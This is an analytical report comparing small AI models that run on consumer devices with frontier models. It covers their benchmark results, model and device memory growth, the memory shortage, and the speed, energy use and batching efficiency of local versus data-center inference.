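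The researchers used exam questions, math problems and short programming exercises, which a model answers in one go. They also assumed that a model's score depends only on its weights, but a reasoning model's score depends heavily on how much it writes before it answers. In Artificial Analysis' results, the same Qwen model with 27 billion parameters scored from 10 with reasoning turned off to 20 at the highest setting, where it wrote more than three times as much. The number of parameters also doesn't determine memory use by itself, since one model may store each parameter in 4 bits and another in 16, or leave a third of them on an SSD.

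The August scores show that density can be misleading. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 63 times as many parameters as Qwen3.8-27B but scored only one point higher. Either Qwen3.8-27B has about 63 times as much ability per parameter, or the tests missed much of what the larger model could do. The second explanation is at least partly right, because a model can hold only about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, so better training cannot keep doubling the number of facts it holds at the same size.

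### What shrinks well and what does not

The index score of a small model is a mixture of very good and very poor results. Artificial Analysis publishes the weight of each test, and applying those weights to Qwen3.8-27B's results shows where its 20 points come from:

| Part of the index | Points available | Points scored |
|---|---|---|
| Office work with files and business software | 25 | 9.9 |
| Coding | 25 | 2.8 |
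| Scientific research tasks | 25 | 0.5 |
| Hard exam questions | 10 | 1.5 |
| Recalling facts | 10 | 1.7 |
| Not giving wrong answers when it lacks the fact | 5 | 3.6 |

Half the total comes from office work, and more points come from avoiding wrong answers than from coding.

**Short questions.** Qwen3.8-27B answers 90.5% of GPQA-Diamond questions correctly, more than any frontier model in Epoch AI's 2025 comparison, where GPT-5 scored 85%. Home devices can now run models with almost all of the ability this test measures, and the test no longer distinguishes much between small and large models, though harder questions still do. On HLE-Diamond, a selection of 1,000 expert-level questions split evenly between reasoning and knowledge, Qwen3.8-27B scores 15% and Inkling 2 Small scores 29%.

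**Coding.** Small models have improved quickly at coding. On DeepSWE v1.1, which tests work on software projects, Qwen3.8-27B scored 30.1 in PrismML's tests. Thinking Machines reported 48.2 for Inkling 2 Mini in November, and Unsloth's guide gives 61.8 for Qwen4-35B-A3B in December. The score doubled in under four months, with a similar number of active parameters or fewer. The exact ratio is unreliable because all three figures come from companies with an interest in the result, and the testing conditions may differ.

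Independent results are less favorable. Qwen3.8-27B succeeds in about 15% of cases on FrontierCode 2.0, a private test that counts a change to a program only if the project's maintainers would accept it. The same model solves 79.8% of the tasks in version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench, where a model works by typing commands into a computer, but only 5.6% in version 4.0. On that newer version, Inkling 2 Small solves 13%, and Anthropic's mid-range Claude Sonnet 5.5, at medium effort, solves 30%. Users will hardly notice the difference between these models when they want a small script, but they will when they want hours of unattended work on a large program. Small models are improving even on the newer Terminal-Bench tests, though. Qwen4-35B-A3B solves 21.2% of the tasks in version 4.1, nearly four times its predecessor's score.

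**Long agent tasks.** Small models can do well on some long tasks. AA-Briefcase simulates business projects that last several weeks, with thousands of emails, spreadsheets and other files, and allows up to 500 steps per task. Judges compare the documents that the models produce, and the results give each model a rating like a chess player's. Qwen3.8-27B is rated 1,391, close to Claude Sonnet 5.5 at medium effort, which is rated 1,439 and would be expected to win about 57% of comparisons between the two. Qwen3.8-27B is also far above GPT-5.5, a leading model of April 2026, which the testers assigned a rating of 1,000 at medium effort. In this kind of work, small models may be only a few months behind the leading ones.

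The files contain the information a model needs for these tasks, and the work is mostly familiar. Scientific research is different, and Qwen3.8-27B scored 0.5% on Terminal-Bench-Science. The benchmark has 70 tasks, and each model attempts each task three times, so that score corresponds to one success in 210 attempts.

Strict grading accounts for some low scores. In GDP.pdf, a model answers questions about long professional documents and gets credit for a task only if it satisfies every criterion, with almost 13 criteria per task. Qwen3.8-27B passes 16.4% of tasks. If success on each criterion were independent, a model would reach that score by meeting each one about 87% of the time. How useful such a model is depends on whether someone checks its work.

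**Stored knowledge.** Facts shrink worst. AA-Omniscience asks 3,000 factual questions without offering answers to choose from, and Qwen3.8-27B gets 17.3% of them right. Two generations of Thinking Machines' "Small" model, as described in Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026), show how little knowledge has to do with progress elsewhere:

| Test | Qwen3.8-27B | Inkling-Small | Inkling 2 Small |
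|---|---|---|---|
| Index v5 | 20 | 13 | 31 |
| Business software tasks (AutomationBench-AA) | 48% | 5% | 46% |
| Coding (FrontierCode 2.0) | 15% | 5% | 25% |
| Office projects (AA-Briefcase rating) | 1,391 | 912 | 1,527 |
| Facts recalled (AA-Omniscience) | 17% | 32% | 34% |

Between July and November, better training raised the "Small" model's score on business software from 5% to 46%, but raised its score for recalling facts by only two percentage points. Qwen3.8-27B performs business software tasks slightly better than a model 22 times its size, but recalls half as many facts. Thinking Machines says that knowledge depends mostly on the total number of parameters, and that Inkling 2 Mini's score for facts is in line with other models of its size.

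A small model can learn to say when it can't answer a question, which for many users makes it safer than a model that recalls more facts. On the questions that Qwen3.8-27B did not get right, it avoided giving a wrong answer 71% of the time. Inkling-Small answered more questions correctly, but avoided giving a wrong answer on only 39% of the rest.

**Search and tools.** Search suits small models because shrinking a model hurts its ability to look up facts less than its ability to remember them. On web-browsing tests, Inkling 2 Mini leads only open-weight models of similar size, so its lead does not show how close small models are to the frontier. Search works best when the missing fact is something a person could look up. A model that lacks background knowledge in a field may fail to choose the right search terms or recognize a bad source.

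A lookup table like the one in Qwen4-35B-A3B could be another way around the limit. Storage is much cheaper than fast memory, so a device could keep a large table of learned patterns on its SSD. The model's overall score does not show whether such tables hold many additional facts or mainly help with common phrases.

All these results may overstate how capable the models are on consumer devices, because Artificial Analysis generally tests open models through companies that host them, not as the compressed files that people run at home. Bonsai 2's collapse on DeepSWE suggests that compression may do the most damage to the abilities in which small models are already weakest.

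### Phones

Phones are a step further down, with room for perhaps 8 billion parameters at 4 bits, and often for fewer.

In March 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) named the 9-billion and 4-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3.5 the most capable models under 15 billion parameters that accept images. They scored 69% and 65% on MMMU-Pro, a test of reasoning about pictures and diagrams. The much larger and newer Qwen3.8-27B scored 76%, so the smaller models lose fairly little of this ability. The gap is wider on the composite index. Dataconomy's *Qwen3.5 4B (Non-reasoning)* gives the 4-billion-parameter model a score of 23 on an older version of that index, on which the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 scored 37, also without reasoning.

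How far models that fit on phones lag behind the frontier depends on the ability being tested, even more than it does for models that fit on gaming cards. Epoch AI's 2025 data include Hunyuan-4B, a model from the Chinese company Tencent that would fit on most phones. In August 2025 it scored 61.1% on GPQA-Diamond, a level the frontier had reached 11 months earlier. On MMLU-Pro, where breadth of knowledge matters more, it scored 51.9%. The frontier had passed that level between November 2023 and February 2024, so Hunyuan-4B was 17 to 21 months behind on this test.

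Most people will use the models that come with their phones. Apple builds its own models into its phones, and Google builds one called Gemini Nano into many Android phones. Both companies aim these models at narrow jobs such as summarizing messages and suggesting replies. Apple (2025), in *Updates to Apple's On-Device and Server Foundation Language Models*, stated that its on-device model, which then had about 3 billion parameters, was not meant as a chatbot for general knowledge. That was a sensible choice because models lose much of their factual knowledge as they get smaller.

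Extreme compression is another way to fit a larger model on a phone, but the 1-bit Bonsai 27B lost much more in tool use than in math. Phones are therefore already plausible for short questions, translation, summaries and simple image tasks. They can't yet handle long agent tasks, even setting speed aside.

### What a steady lag means

Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) concludes from the short lag that any ability that appears at the frontier is likely to be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year, which leaves regulators few good options.

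Some abilities have a fixed threshold, such as writing a working program or a convincing fraudulent message. Once a model on a gaming card can do these things, it remains able to do them however far the frontier moves. Estimates from 2026 suggest allowing somewhat more than a year for such abilities to get from the frontier to a gaming card, and longer for phones. But the average lag is biased toward abilities that small models pick up easily, because a lag can be measured only after a small model has caught up. Nobody knows yet how long small models will take to reach today's frontier in scientific research tasks. Abilities that depend on a broad store of facts may arrive late, or only with the help of search.

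A steady lag matters much more to the owner of a gaming card when success depends on having a better model than someone else, as in financial trading or in attacking and defending computer systems. The gap in capability is roughly the lag multiplied by the rate at which frontier models improve. Epoch AI estimates that frontier models gained about 6 points a year on its Capabilities Index before reasoning models arrived and have gained 14 a year since. A one-year lag therefore now means a gap of about 14 points, roughly the distance from o1-mini to GPT-5. On Artificial Analysis' scale, the best model's lead over the best small model grew from 38 points in late October 2026 to 40 in early December, even though small models gained 5 points in that time.

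The lag could change. Epoch AI attributes it to distillation, to open-weight developers who have increased their training about as fast as the frontier companies, and to better gaming cards. Distillation requires access to a stronger model's output, which its owner can restrict. Open-weight developers can stop publishing their weights. Better cards help only if they have enough memory for the models people want to run.

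## Whether consumer device memory is keeping up with the size of frontier models

The best gaming card on sale has 8 GB more memory than the best one in 2020. Between July 2024 and July 2026, the largest leading open-weight model grew from 405 billion parameters to 2.8 trillion, which adds about 1,200 GB at 4 bits per weight. Small models can improve even if neither figure changes, but the widening gap makes the strongest open models harder to run at home.

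### How fast the models have grown

Developers rarely publish the sizes of closed models, so most of the evidence comes from open-weight models. Some recent models were released at 4 bits per weight and older ones at 8 or 16, so the table gives the size of the weights both as released and at 4 bits.

| Model | Date | Total parameters (billions) | Active parameters (billions) | Weights as released | Weights at 4 bits |
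|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (closed; size is an estimate) | June 2023 | 1,800 | Not public | Not public | 900 GB |
| Llama 2 70B | July 2023 | 70 | 70 | 140 GB (16-bit) | 35 GB |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 405 | 405 | 810 GB (16-bit) | 203 GB |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 671 | 37 | 671 GB (8-bit) | 336 GB |
| GLM-4.5 | July 2025 | 355 | 32 | 710 GB (16-bit) | 178 GB |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1,040 | 32 | 1,040 GB (8-bit) | 520 GB |
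| GLM-5 | February 2026 | 744 | 40 | 1,488 GB (16-bit) | 372 GB |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 1,600 | 49 | Over 800 GB (4-bit and 8-bit) | 800 GB |
| Inkling | July 2026 | 975 | 41 | 1,950 GB (16-bit) or 488 GB (4-bit) | 488 GB |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2,800 | 104 | 1,400 GB (4-bit) | 1,400 GB |

Most developers have increased the size of their models in jumps. DeepSeek's models stayed the same size through V3.2, which FriendliAI's *DeepSeek V4 Flash* lists at 671 billion parameters, and then more than doubled with V4 Pro. Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, also doubled the size of its models once, according to BestHub's *GLM-5 Unveiled*, and has barely changed it since. The largest jump came from Moonshot AI, another Chinese company. Its Kimi K2 had 1.04 trillion parameters, according to AgentWiki's *Moonshot AI Kimi K2*, and a year later Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* listed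 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3. Alibaba's largest open model is also large, at 2.4 trillion parameters, according to Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 2.4T A95B*.

The largest open models grew in size by a factor of 2.6 a year from Llama 3.1 405B to Kimi K3. Measuring from Llama 2 gives a factor of 3.4, but larger, weaker open models already existed in 2023, so the lower rate is the better guide.

Even that rate may exaggerate how fast frontier models have grown. Epoch AI lists GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion parameters, which OpenAI has never confirmed. If that figure is right, Kimi K3 is only about one and a half times the size of a closed model from three years earlier, or growth of 15% a year. Open developers may have spent those years catching up to a size that closed developers had already reached. Nobody outside the companies knows how large today's best closed models are.

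The released weight files grew much more slowly than the parameter counts, from 810 GB for Llama 3.1 405B to 1,400 GB for Kimi K3, or about 31% a year, because developers moved from 16 bits per weight to 4. Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3 to work with 4-bit weights from the fine-tuning stage onward. But home users could already compress 16-bit models to 4 bits themselves, so they gained better quality at 4 bits rather than a smaller file. Developers also can't repeat a reduction this large. Ternary weights would cut the size by a little more than half, leaving little room for further reduction.

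The models that developers sell as small or fast are growing too. Thinking Machines' first "Small" model, from July, had 276 billion parameters, according to Artificial Analysis' *Inkling Small lands within a point of Inkling* (2026), and its November successor had 594 billion. DeepSeek's V4-Flash, from April, had 284 billion. V4.1-Flash, which DeepSeek introduced in September as the smallest model of a new family, has 552 billion. At 4 bits per parameter, it needs 276 GB, more than eight times the memory of the best gaming card.

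Models can also improve without getting larger. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai made GLM-5.3 better at coding and agent work solely by fine-tuning GLM-5.2. SemiAnalysis cites a score of 60 for GLM-5.3 on Artificial Analysis' index in August 2026, the same as Kimi K3, which is nearly four times as large.

### Why sparse models suit data centers

Between Llama 3.1 405B and Kimi K3, total parameters rose sevenfold while active parameters fell to about a quarter. Llama used all its weights for every token, but the largest models since then have been mixtures of experts, which use only some of theirs. Total parameters determine how much memory a model needs, and active parameters largely determine its speed. Developers have therefore been using more memory to save computation, which is good for data centers but usually bad for a single user.

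Kimi K3 shows why. It picks 16 of the 896 selectable experts in a layer for each token, or 1.8% of them. Suppose a data center processes one token for each of 100 users at the same time. If each token's experts were a random choice, the share of the layer's experts in use would be:

1 − (1 − 16/896)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 84%

In practice, some experts are chosen more often than others, but most of the memory is still used at every step, and the users share its cost. A person running Kimi K3 alone would need the same 1,400 GB, though each token uses about 52 GB of it.

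A small dense model, which uses all its weights for every token, can need less memory but more computation per token than a much larger sparse model. *The Desktop Frontier* (Osman, 2026) compares two Qwen models released within a few months of each other. The dense Qwen3.6-27B has about one-fifteenth as many parameters as the sparse Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, but uses 27 billion per token, compared with 17 billion for the larger model. The dense model does better on some coding tests, but the larger model does better in several comparisons of knowledge and reasoning. Dense models run slowly on weak hardware, so developers have begun to make sparse models small enough for one device, such as Inkling 2 Mini and Qwen4-35B-A3B.

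### The cache in long agent runs

An agent that works for hours accumulates a long record of files, commands and results, and the KV cache grows with it. For Qwen3.8-27B, the cache takes about 64 kilobytes per token. Qwen allows users to extend the model's context to a million tokens. A cache of that length would take about 65 GB, or twice the memory of an RTX 5090, before counting the weights.

Newer designs have nearly eliminated this problem. DeepSeek puts the main cache of V4.1-Flash at 890 bytes per token, partly because the model stores it at 4 bits and shares much of it between layers. A million tokens then take 0.89 GB, about 1/74 of what they take in Qwen3.8-27B. V4.1-Flash is far too large for a gaming card, but nothing obvious prevents developers from using similar caches in small models, so the weights are the more lasting obstacle.

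### How slowly device memory has grown

Some devices have kept up much better than others:

| Device | 2020 | 2023 | 2025 | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top gaming card | 24 GB | 24 GB | 32 GB | 6% |
| Cheapest MacBook Air | 8 GB | 8 GB | 16 GB | 15% |
| iPhone Pro | 6 GB | 8 GB | 12 GB | 15% |
| Largest Mac with memory shared by processor and graphics chip | 16 GB | 192 GB | 512 GB | 100% |

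The last row overstates the trend, because in 2020 Apple put its first shared-memory chips only in entry-level computers. Still, memory did grow from 192 to 512 GB in two years. Nvidia entered the same market in 2025 with the DGX Spark, a small desktop computer with 128 GB.

Few people own machines with a lot of memory. Judging by Steam's survey, the typical player probably has 8 to 16 GB of graphics memory, and the average new phone and most new laptops have around 8 GB. People also keep their devices for years, so the devices in use have less memory on average than those on sale.

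In July 2023, Llama 2 70B at 4 bits needed about one and a half times the memory of the top gaming card. The largest model in the table needed 8 times the top card's memory in July 2024, 16 times in July 2025 and 44 times in July 2026. The most expensive Macs kept up for longer. The 512 GB Mac from 2025 could hold DeepSeek-R1 at 4 bits, but Kimi K2 was slightly too large for it a few months later, and Kimi K3 would need the memory of almost three.

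If these rates continue, device memory will never catch up with the size of frontier models. Even if models stopped growing now, a gaming card whose memory increased by 6% a year would take about 65 years to hold Kimi K3. If card memory instead doubled every two years, it would take 11 years. If models grow by only 15% a year, the rate based on the GPT-4 estimate, iPhones and basic laptops would keep pace but get no closer, and gaming cards would continue to fall behind.

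### The memory shortage

Since late 2025, a shortage has made memory much more expensive. Analysys Mason's *Memory chip shortages worldwide will present mobile operators with difficult choices* (2026) attributes the shortage to chipmakers diverting production on a large scale from phones and personal computers to AI infrastructure. *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* (2026), from the market research firm IDC, reports that by August 2026 the costs of working memory (DRAM) and flash storage (NAND) had risen by more than 300% in a year. *Mobile DRAM Contract Prices Keep Rising and Squeeze Smartphone Builds* (2026) relays a TrendForce forecast that the price of the memory used in newer phones would rise by about 80% in the second quarter.

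Manufacturers have passed part of the higher cost of memory on to buyers and offset the rest by limiting how much memory they install. IDC expects the average price of a phone to rise by 27.6% in 2026, to $581. Before the shortage, the next step for expensive phones was 16 GB, and 20 GB would eventually become mainstream to support AI on the device, according to an earlier report mentioned in Wccftech's *DRAM shortage could force smartphone manufacturers to re-introduce 4GB RAM devices*. IDC (2025) then predicted that the best phones of 2026 would stay at 12 GB, and TrendForce expects mid-range phones to return to 8 GB. In February, IDC (2026) warned that a phone with 12 GB of memory and 256 GB of storage might be replaced by one with 8 GB and 128 GB at the same price, and that basic computers could lose memory too.

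The average of 8.5 GB per phone may understate the problem, because manufacturers are abandoning the cheapest phones, which tend to have the least memory. Sales of phones under $100 fell by almost 60% in the second quarter. Dropping those phones raises the average even if no other phone gets more memory. IDC also expects total shipments to fall by 16.7%, so the average would have to rise by 20% to keep the total memory in new phones constant.

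There is less evidence about gaming cards. Nvidia's top card has stayed at 32 GB since January 2025. Osman says RTX 3090s, which have 24 GB and came out in 2020, now sell for more than their original price. That would fit a shortage of high-memory cards, but Osman gives no price data.

AI demand seems to be slowing the growth of memory in consumer devices, especially phones. Data centers can outbid phone makers for memory because many users share each gigabyte. The shortage has also made flash storage expensive, so it is harder to work around limited memory by keeping a model's experts or lookup tables in flash.

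The shortage's effect on device memory may be temporary. IDC expects memory prices to keep rising until at least 2028 and supply to stabilize that year. Memory makers have often built too much capacity after a shortage, and a glut could quickly bring more memory to ordinary devices. But device memory would have to grow far faster than it did before the shortage to catch up with the largest models.

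### A forecast for late 2027

A device without room for a large model's weights can still run a smaller model that is as capable. In mid-2026, Osman, who runs a company that helps people deploy AI on their own hardware, predicted that a single 32 GB RTX 5090 graphics card would run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 by late 2027. GLM-5.2 was then the leading open-weight model, according to Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026). Z.ai gives its size as 744 billion parameters, although the published files contain about 753 billion. Osman says that running it takes a DGX Station, an Nvidia workstation, or a server with eight professional graphics cards.

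The forecast roughly follows from the densing law. To get from 744 billion parameters to the 40 billion that fit on a 32 GB card, the parameter count has to halve 4.2 times, which takes about 15 months at the law's rate. Osman allowed 17 or 18 months.

Judged by benchmark scores, much of the forecast came true within months. In August, Qwen3.8-27B came within a point of GLM-5.2 on Artificial Analysis' index, as Willison noted, and at 4 bits it fits easily on the card. The individual tests give a more mixed picture:

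| Test | GLM-5.2 | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, August 2026 | 53 | 52 |
| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 89% | 90.5% |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | 78% | 79.8% |
| Office projects (AA-Briefcase rating) | 1,260 | 1,391 |
| Software projects (DeepSWE v1.1) | 46.2 | 30.1 |
| Facts recalled (AA-Omniscience) | 25.1% | 17.3% |

These results come from different months, and the two DeepSWE scores come from different testers, so small differences mean little. The gap on DeepSWE was large, but two newer models that fit on the card have closed it. By their developers' own figures, Inkling 2 Mini narrowly passed GLM-5.2 on this test in November, and Qwen4-35B-A3B passed it by a wide margin in December, about a year before Osman's date.

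GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8-27B are harder to compare on scientific research tasks because no comparable score for GLM-5.2 is available. In the results accompanying Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026), GLM-5.3-Flash, a related model with 320 billion parameters, scored 4.8% on Terminal-Bench-Science, and Qwen3.8-27B scored 0.5%. Vultr, a cloud company that hosts the GLM models, describes GLM-5.3-Flash as better than GLM-5.2, so GLM-5.2's lead over Qwen3.8-27B may be smaller.

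Factual recall, which depends mostly on a model's size, is the part of the forecast most likely to fail. But GLM-5.2 doesn't set a very high standard. Inkling-Small recalls 32% of the facts with just over a third as many parameters as GLM-5.2, so a model that fits on the card might reach 25% by late 2027, especially with a lookup table on the SSD.

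## Speed, energy and cost per token on one device and in a data center

If a model fits in a device's memory, its speed for a single user depends mostly on memory bandwidth. Energy and cost per token depend more on how many requests share the hardware, which is where data centers have their largest advantage.

### The decode ceiling

A chip has to read the active weights again for every token it writes, which puts a ceiling on the speed a single user can get:

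tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of weights read per token

A high-end laptop chip that reads 614 GB per second can generate at most 614 ÷ 54 ≈ 11 tokens per second with a dense 27-billion-parameter model at 16 bits per weight, because it reads 54 GB per token. Inkling 2 Mini requires 5.4 billion weight reads per token, or 10.8 GB at 16 bits, so the same chip can generate at most about 57 tokens per second with it.

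Only 3.1 billion of those reads are of different weights, according to Artificial Analysis. The other 2.3 billion come from running the looped layers two more times. Looping saves memory space, but the chip still has to fetch the looped weights again on every pass, because they take up about 2.3 GB at 16 bits, far more than its internal cache can hold. If the cache could hold them between passes, the maximum speed would rise to about 99 tokens per second.

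Quantizing to 4 bits per weight saves both, and raises the ceilings on the same laptop to about 45 tokens per second for the dense model and 227 for Inkling 2 Mini. The table gives the 4-bit ceilings for chips whose bandwidth Saad-Falcon and colleagues list.

| Chip | Memory bandwidth | Dense 4B model | Inkling 2 Mini | Dense 27B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 16 Pro | 60 GB/s | 30 | Does not fit | Does not fit |
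| Apple M4 Max (Mac) | 546 GB/s | 273 | 202 | 40 |
| Nvidia RTX 6000 Ada (workstation card) | 960 GB/s | 480 | 356 | 71 |
| Nvidia H200 (data center) | 4,800 GB/s | 2,400 | 1,780 | 356 |
| Nvidia B200 (data center) | 8,000 GB/s | 4,000 | 2,960 | 593 |

Most people read about five or six tokens per second, so even 11 tokens per second is fast enough for ordinary chat. It is too slow for agents or for models that reason at length before answering. Qwen3.8-27B writes about 110,000 tokens per task on Artificial Analysis' index, which would take nearly three hours at 11 tokens per second and about 40 minutes at 45.

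The chip also has to read the KV cache for every token it generates, so generation slows down as the text gets longer. With 100,000 tokens of text, Qwen3.8-27B's cache adds about 6.5 GB to the 13.5 GB of 4-bit weights, which lowers the maximum speed on the 614 GB/s laptop from 45 tokens per second to 31. At the model's full native context length, the maximum is 20 tokens per second.

Speculative decoding gets past the ceiling by having a small, fast model predict the next few tokens, which the main model then checks together in a single reading of its weights. When the predictions are right, the device produces several tokens per reading. The gain depends on how predictable the text is.

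### Measured speeds, heat and batteries

Real devices fall well short of the ceiling, and phones also slow down as they get hot. *LLM Inference at the Edge* (Tummalapalli, Pal and colleagues, 2026) tested a 4-bit version of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on two phones, a gaming laptop and a Raspberry Pi (a small hobbyist computer) with an added AI chip. The model wrote a long essay 20 times on each device, with one-second breaks between runs.

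The model's weights take up about 0.75 GB, so the ceiling on the iPhone 16 Pro is 80 tokens per second. The phone peaked at 40.5. By the third essay it was warm and had slowed to about 25, and it held steady at 23.7 for the last four essays, less than a third of the ceiling. The Samsung Galaxy S24 Ultra slowed from 12.2 tokens per second to about 10, even though the researchers kept its screen off and chose settings that limited the heat. It had throttled more with less cautious settings. The laptop's RTX 4050 graphics chip averaged 131.7 tokens per second and did not overheat.

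The laptop's weakness was its battery life, since writing the 20 essays used 12% of its battery. The researchers estimate two to three hours of continuous use per charge, but by their own timings the essays took less than six minutes, which implies that a full charge would last less than an hour. The iPhone used only 5% of its battery in about 11 minutes, so it could write for more than three and a half hours.

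Phones run larger models more slowly. *HybridInfer* (2026) measured 14 to 24 tokens per second for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on a cool Android phone and 4 to 13 under sustained load. The phone also crashed under sustained load and on long prompts, sometimes while it was cool. The researchers blame immature software more than the hardware.

Pausing to cool down doesn't help a hot phone get more done. *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* (2026) studied training, which involves more computation than inference but meets the same heat limit. The phone settled at about half its initial speed. It got less done per hour with short pauses after every step, or with two minutes of rest after every ten minutes of work, than it did running continuously. With three-second pauses, the phone cooled and each step became faster, but it completed about a fifth fewer steps. Continuous work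 already produced as much heat as the case could shed. A phone that answers an occasional question therefore runs at the faster, cool speed, while one running an agent all day runs at the slower speed.

A phone has to process the prompt, a step called prefill, before it can generate a response. The iPhone processed about 600 prompt tokens per second, so a 10,000-token document would take about 16 seconds. Prefill computation grows roughly in proportion to a model's active parameters, so an 8-billion-parameter model would take about a minute and a half to process the same document. The Galaxy took 91 seconds to process a prompt of only 258 tokens, mostly because its software split the prompt into small pieces to limit heat.

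### How batching shares one reading of the weights

Batching uses arithmetic units that would sit idle if the chip served only one user. Each time the chip fetches a weight, it applies that weight to the current token of every user in the batch.

An H200 serving Qwen3.8-27B at 4 bits can read the 13.5 GB of weights 356 times a second. Ignoring the KV caches, one user could get up to 356 tokens per second. Ten users could each get that speed, for a total of 3,560 tokens per second, because each read of the weights can serve all ten.

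The gain eventually runs out, for two reasons. The first is the GPU's computing speed. Each token takes about two operations per weight, or 54 billion for this model. An H200 can do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, enough for at most 18,000 tokens. If the caches took no time to read, 52 users would reach that limit, and adding more would only slow everyone down.

The second is the KV cache. Users share the weights, but each user's cache is different, so it takes its own space in memory and its own time to read. The H200 has 141 GB of memory, which leaves about 127 GB for caches. The table shows the most that memory bandwidth allows when that space is full:

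| Text per user | Users that fit | Speed for one user alone | Speed per user when full | Total when full | Gain from batching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tokens | 194 | 339 per second | 34 per second | 6,600 per second | 20-fold |
| 100,000 tokens | 19 | 239 per second | 35 per second | 660 per second | 3-fold |

With long texts, the chip spends about 90% of its time reading caches that each serve only one user, so batching helps little. Data centers are therefore most efficient with short chats and lose much of their advantage with long agent runs, unless the model has a compact cache like that of DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash.

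Saad-Falcon and colleagues measured how batching queries affects energy use on a B200 running Qwen3-8B. Processing 64 queries at a time instead of one cut the energy per query from 6,449 joules to 548, about a twelfth as much. The chip's power draw rose from 255 to 883 watts, which implies that it completed about 41 times as many queries per second, though each user's answer took about one and a half times as long. For gpt-oss-120B, a mixture-of-experts model, batching improved energy efficiency almost 20-fold.

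A home device usually has only one request to work on. But its owner could run several agents at once and batch their requests, as long as their caches fit in memory.

### Energy per token

A watt is one joule per second, so the energy a token takes follows directly from power and speed:

joules per token = watts ÷ tokens per second

The RTX 4050 laptop drew 34.1 W at 131.7 tokens per second, or 0.26 J per token. The Raspberry Pi wrote only 6.9 tokens per second but drew just 1.87 W, so it used nearly the same energy per token, 0.27 J. Counting the time the laptop spent reading the prompt raises its figure to about 0.30 J.

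These figures are rough. The laptop figure covers only the graphics chip, not the rest of the machine, which draws about 15 W even when idle. The Raspberry Pi figure is supposed to cover the whole system, but it is only about half of the 3.5 W that Tummalapalli and colleagues list for the same system at idle. They estimated the Galaxy's 0.14 J per token from its battery readings, and warn that the three numbers are not directly comparable.

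Energy per token also rises as the model processes more text, because the chip has to read a larger cache. *Understanding the Energy Scaling of Large Language Model Inference Across Context Lengths* (2026) therefore compares models by how steeply their energy per token rises with text length.

### The Intelligence per Watt study

Energy per token doesn't measure the quality of the answer. To account for both energy use and quality, Saad-Falcon and colleagues divided a model's accuracy by the power the chip drew and called the result intelligence per watt. They tested more than 20 models on eight types of chip, using about one million queries. Half of the queries were real ChatGPT prompts, most of the rest were reasoning questions, and the remainder were multiple-choice exam questions. None of the queries had follow-ups.

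The study counted a model as local if it had at most 20 billion active parameters. For chat prompts, a local model succeeded if an AI judge rated its answer at least as good as one from Qwen3-235B, a much larger open model. For the other questions, its answer had to match a reference answer.

The best-known result is that local models could handle 88.7% of the queries. No single model came close to that:

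| Model | Weights at 4 bits | Share of queries answered successfully |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2 GB | 49% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4 GB | 58% |
| Qwen3-14B | 7 GB | 60% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 10 GB | 67% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 60 GB | 71% |
| Whichever of the 20 or more models did best on each query | | 88.7% |

To get 88.7%, a user would need all the models and a way to know in advance which one would answer correctly. Choosing the best of many answers after the fact also counts lucky guesses as successes. If 20 models guessed independently among ten options, at least one would be right 88% of the time. The researchers acknowledge a selection effect of this kind, which explains how the local models together beat the best of three frontier models on three of the four sets of questions. A more realistic figure for a 16 GB gaming card is the 67% that gpt-oss-20b achieved in 2025, and newer small models would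 probably do better. Success also varied by subject, and even the best-of-all figure fell to about 60% for technical fields such as architecture and engineering.

The study also found that intelligence per watt improved 5.3-fold from 2023 to 2025. Better models contributed a factor of 3.1, as the best local model's success rate rose from 23% to 71%. Better chips contributed a factor of 1.7. Part of the improvement came from using larger machines. The 2023 model fits in 24 GB of memory when quantized to 4 bits, whereas the 2025 model ran on a Mac with 128 GB. The 2023 chip was also old by then, with a data sheet from 2019.

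Intelligence per watt can mislead, because it ignores how long an answer takes. A chip that draws a tenth of the power but takes ten times as long scores ten times better, though it uses the same energy. Running Qwen3-4B at 4 bits, the iPhone had about seven times the intelligence per watt of the M4 Max. But it took 37 seconds per query, compared with 3.5 for the M4 Max, and its accuracy per joule was only twice as high.

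When running the same model one query at a time, Nvidia's B200 data-center chip had 1.4 times the accuracy per watt of the M4 Max, a chip used in Macs, and 1.6 to 2.3 times its accuracy per joule. A data-center chip from SambaNova had 6.5 to 7.4 times the M4 Max's accuracy per joule.

The Mac's figures look doubtful. Dividing each Qwen3 model's accuracy by its accuracy per watt gives a power draw of about 353 W for the Mac's graphics chip and 253 W for the B200. But the paper also says its machines draw between 145 and 1,000 W, and only the Mac can be the one at 145 W. If the Mac drew 145 W, its energy per query for Qwen3-8B would fall from about 15,000 J to about 6,200 J, close to the B200's.

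Batching still leaves the data center far ahead on energy. The B200 used 548 J per query, and the Mac used 11 to 28 times as much, depending on which power figure is right. Cooling and power losses narrow the gap only a little. Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard* assumes that an average US data center draws 1.45 W for every watt that reaches its computers, which would raise 548 J to about 800 J.

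In a smaller test of 245 agent tasks, which required tools or many steps, the Mac's success rate was about two percentage points below that of a server with eight Nvidia H100 chips running the same models. The Mac took about 11 times as long and, by the study's power readings, used two to three times as much energy.

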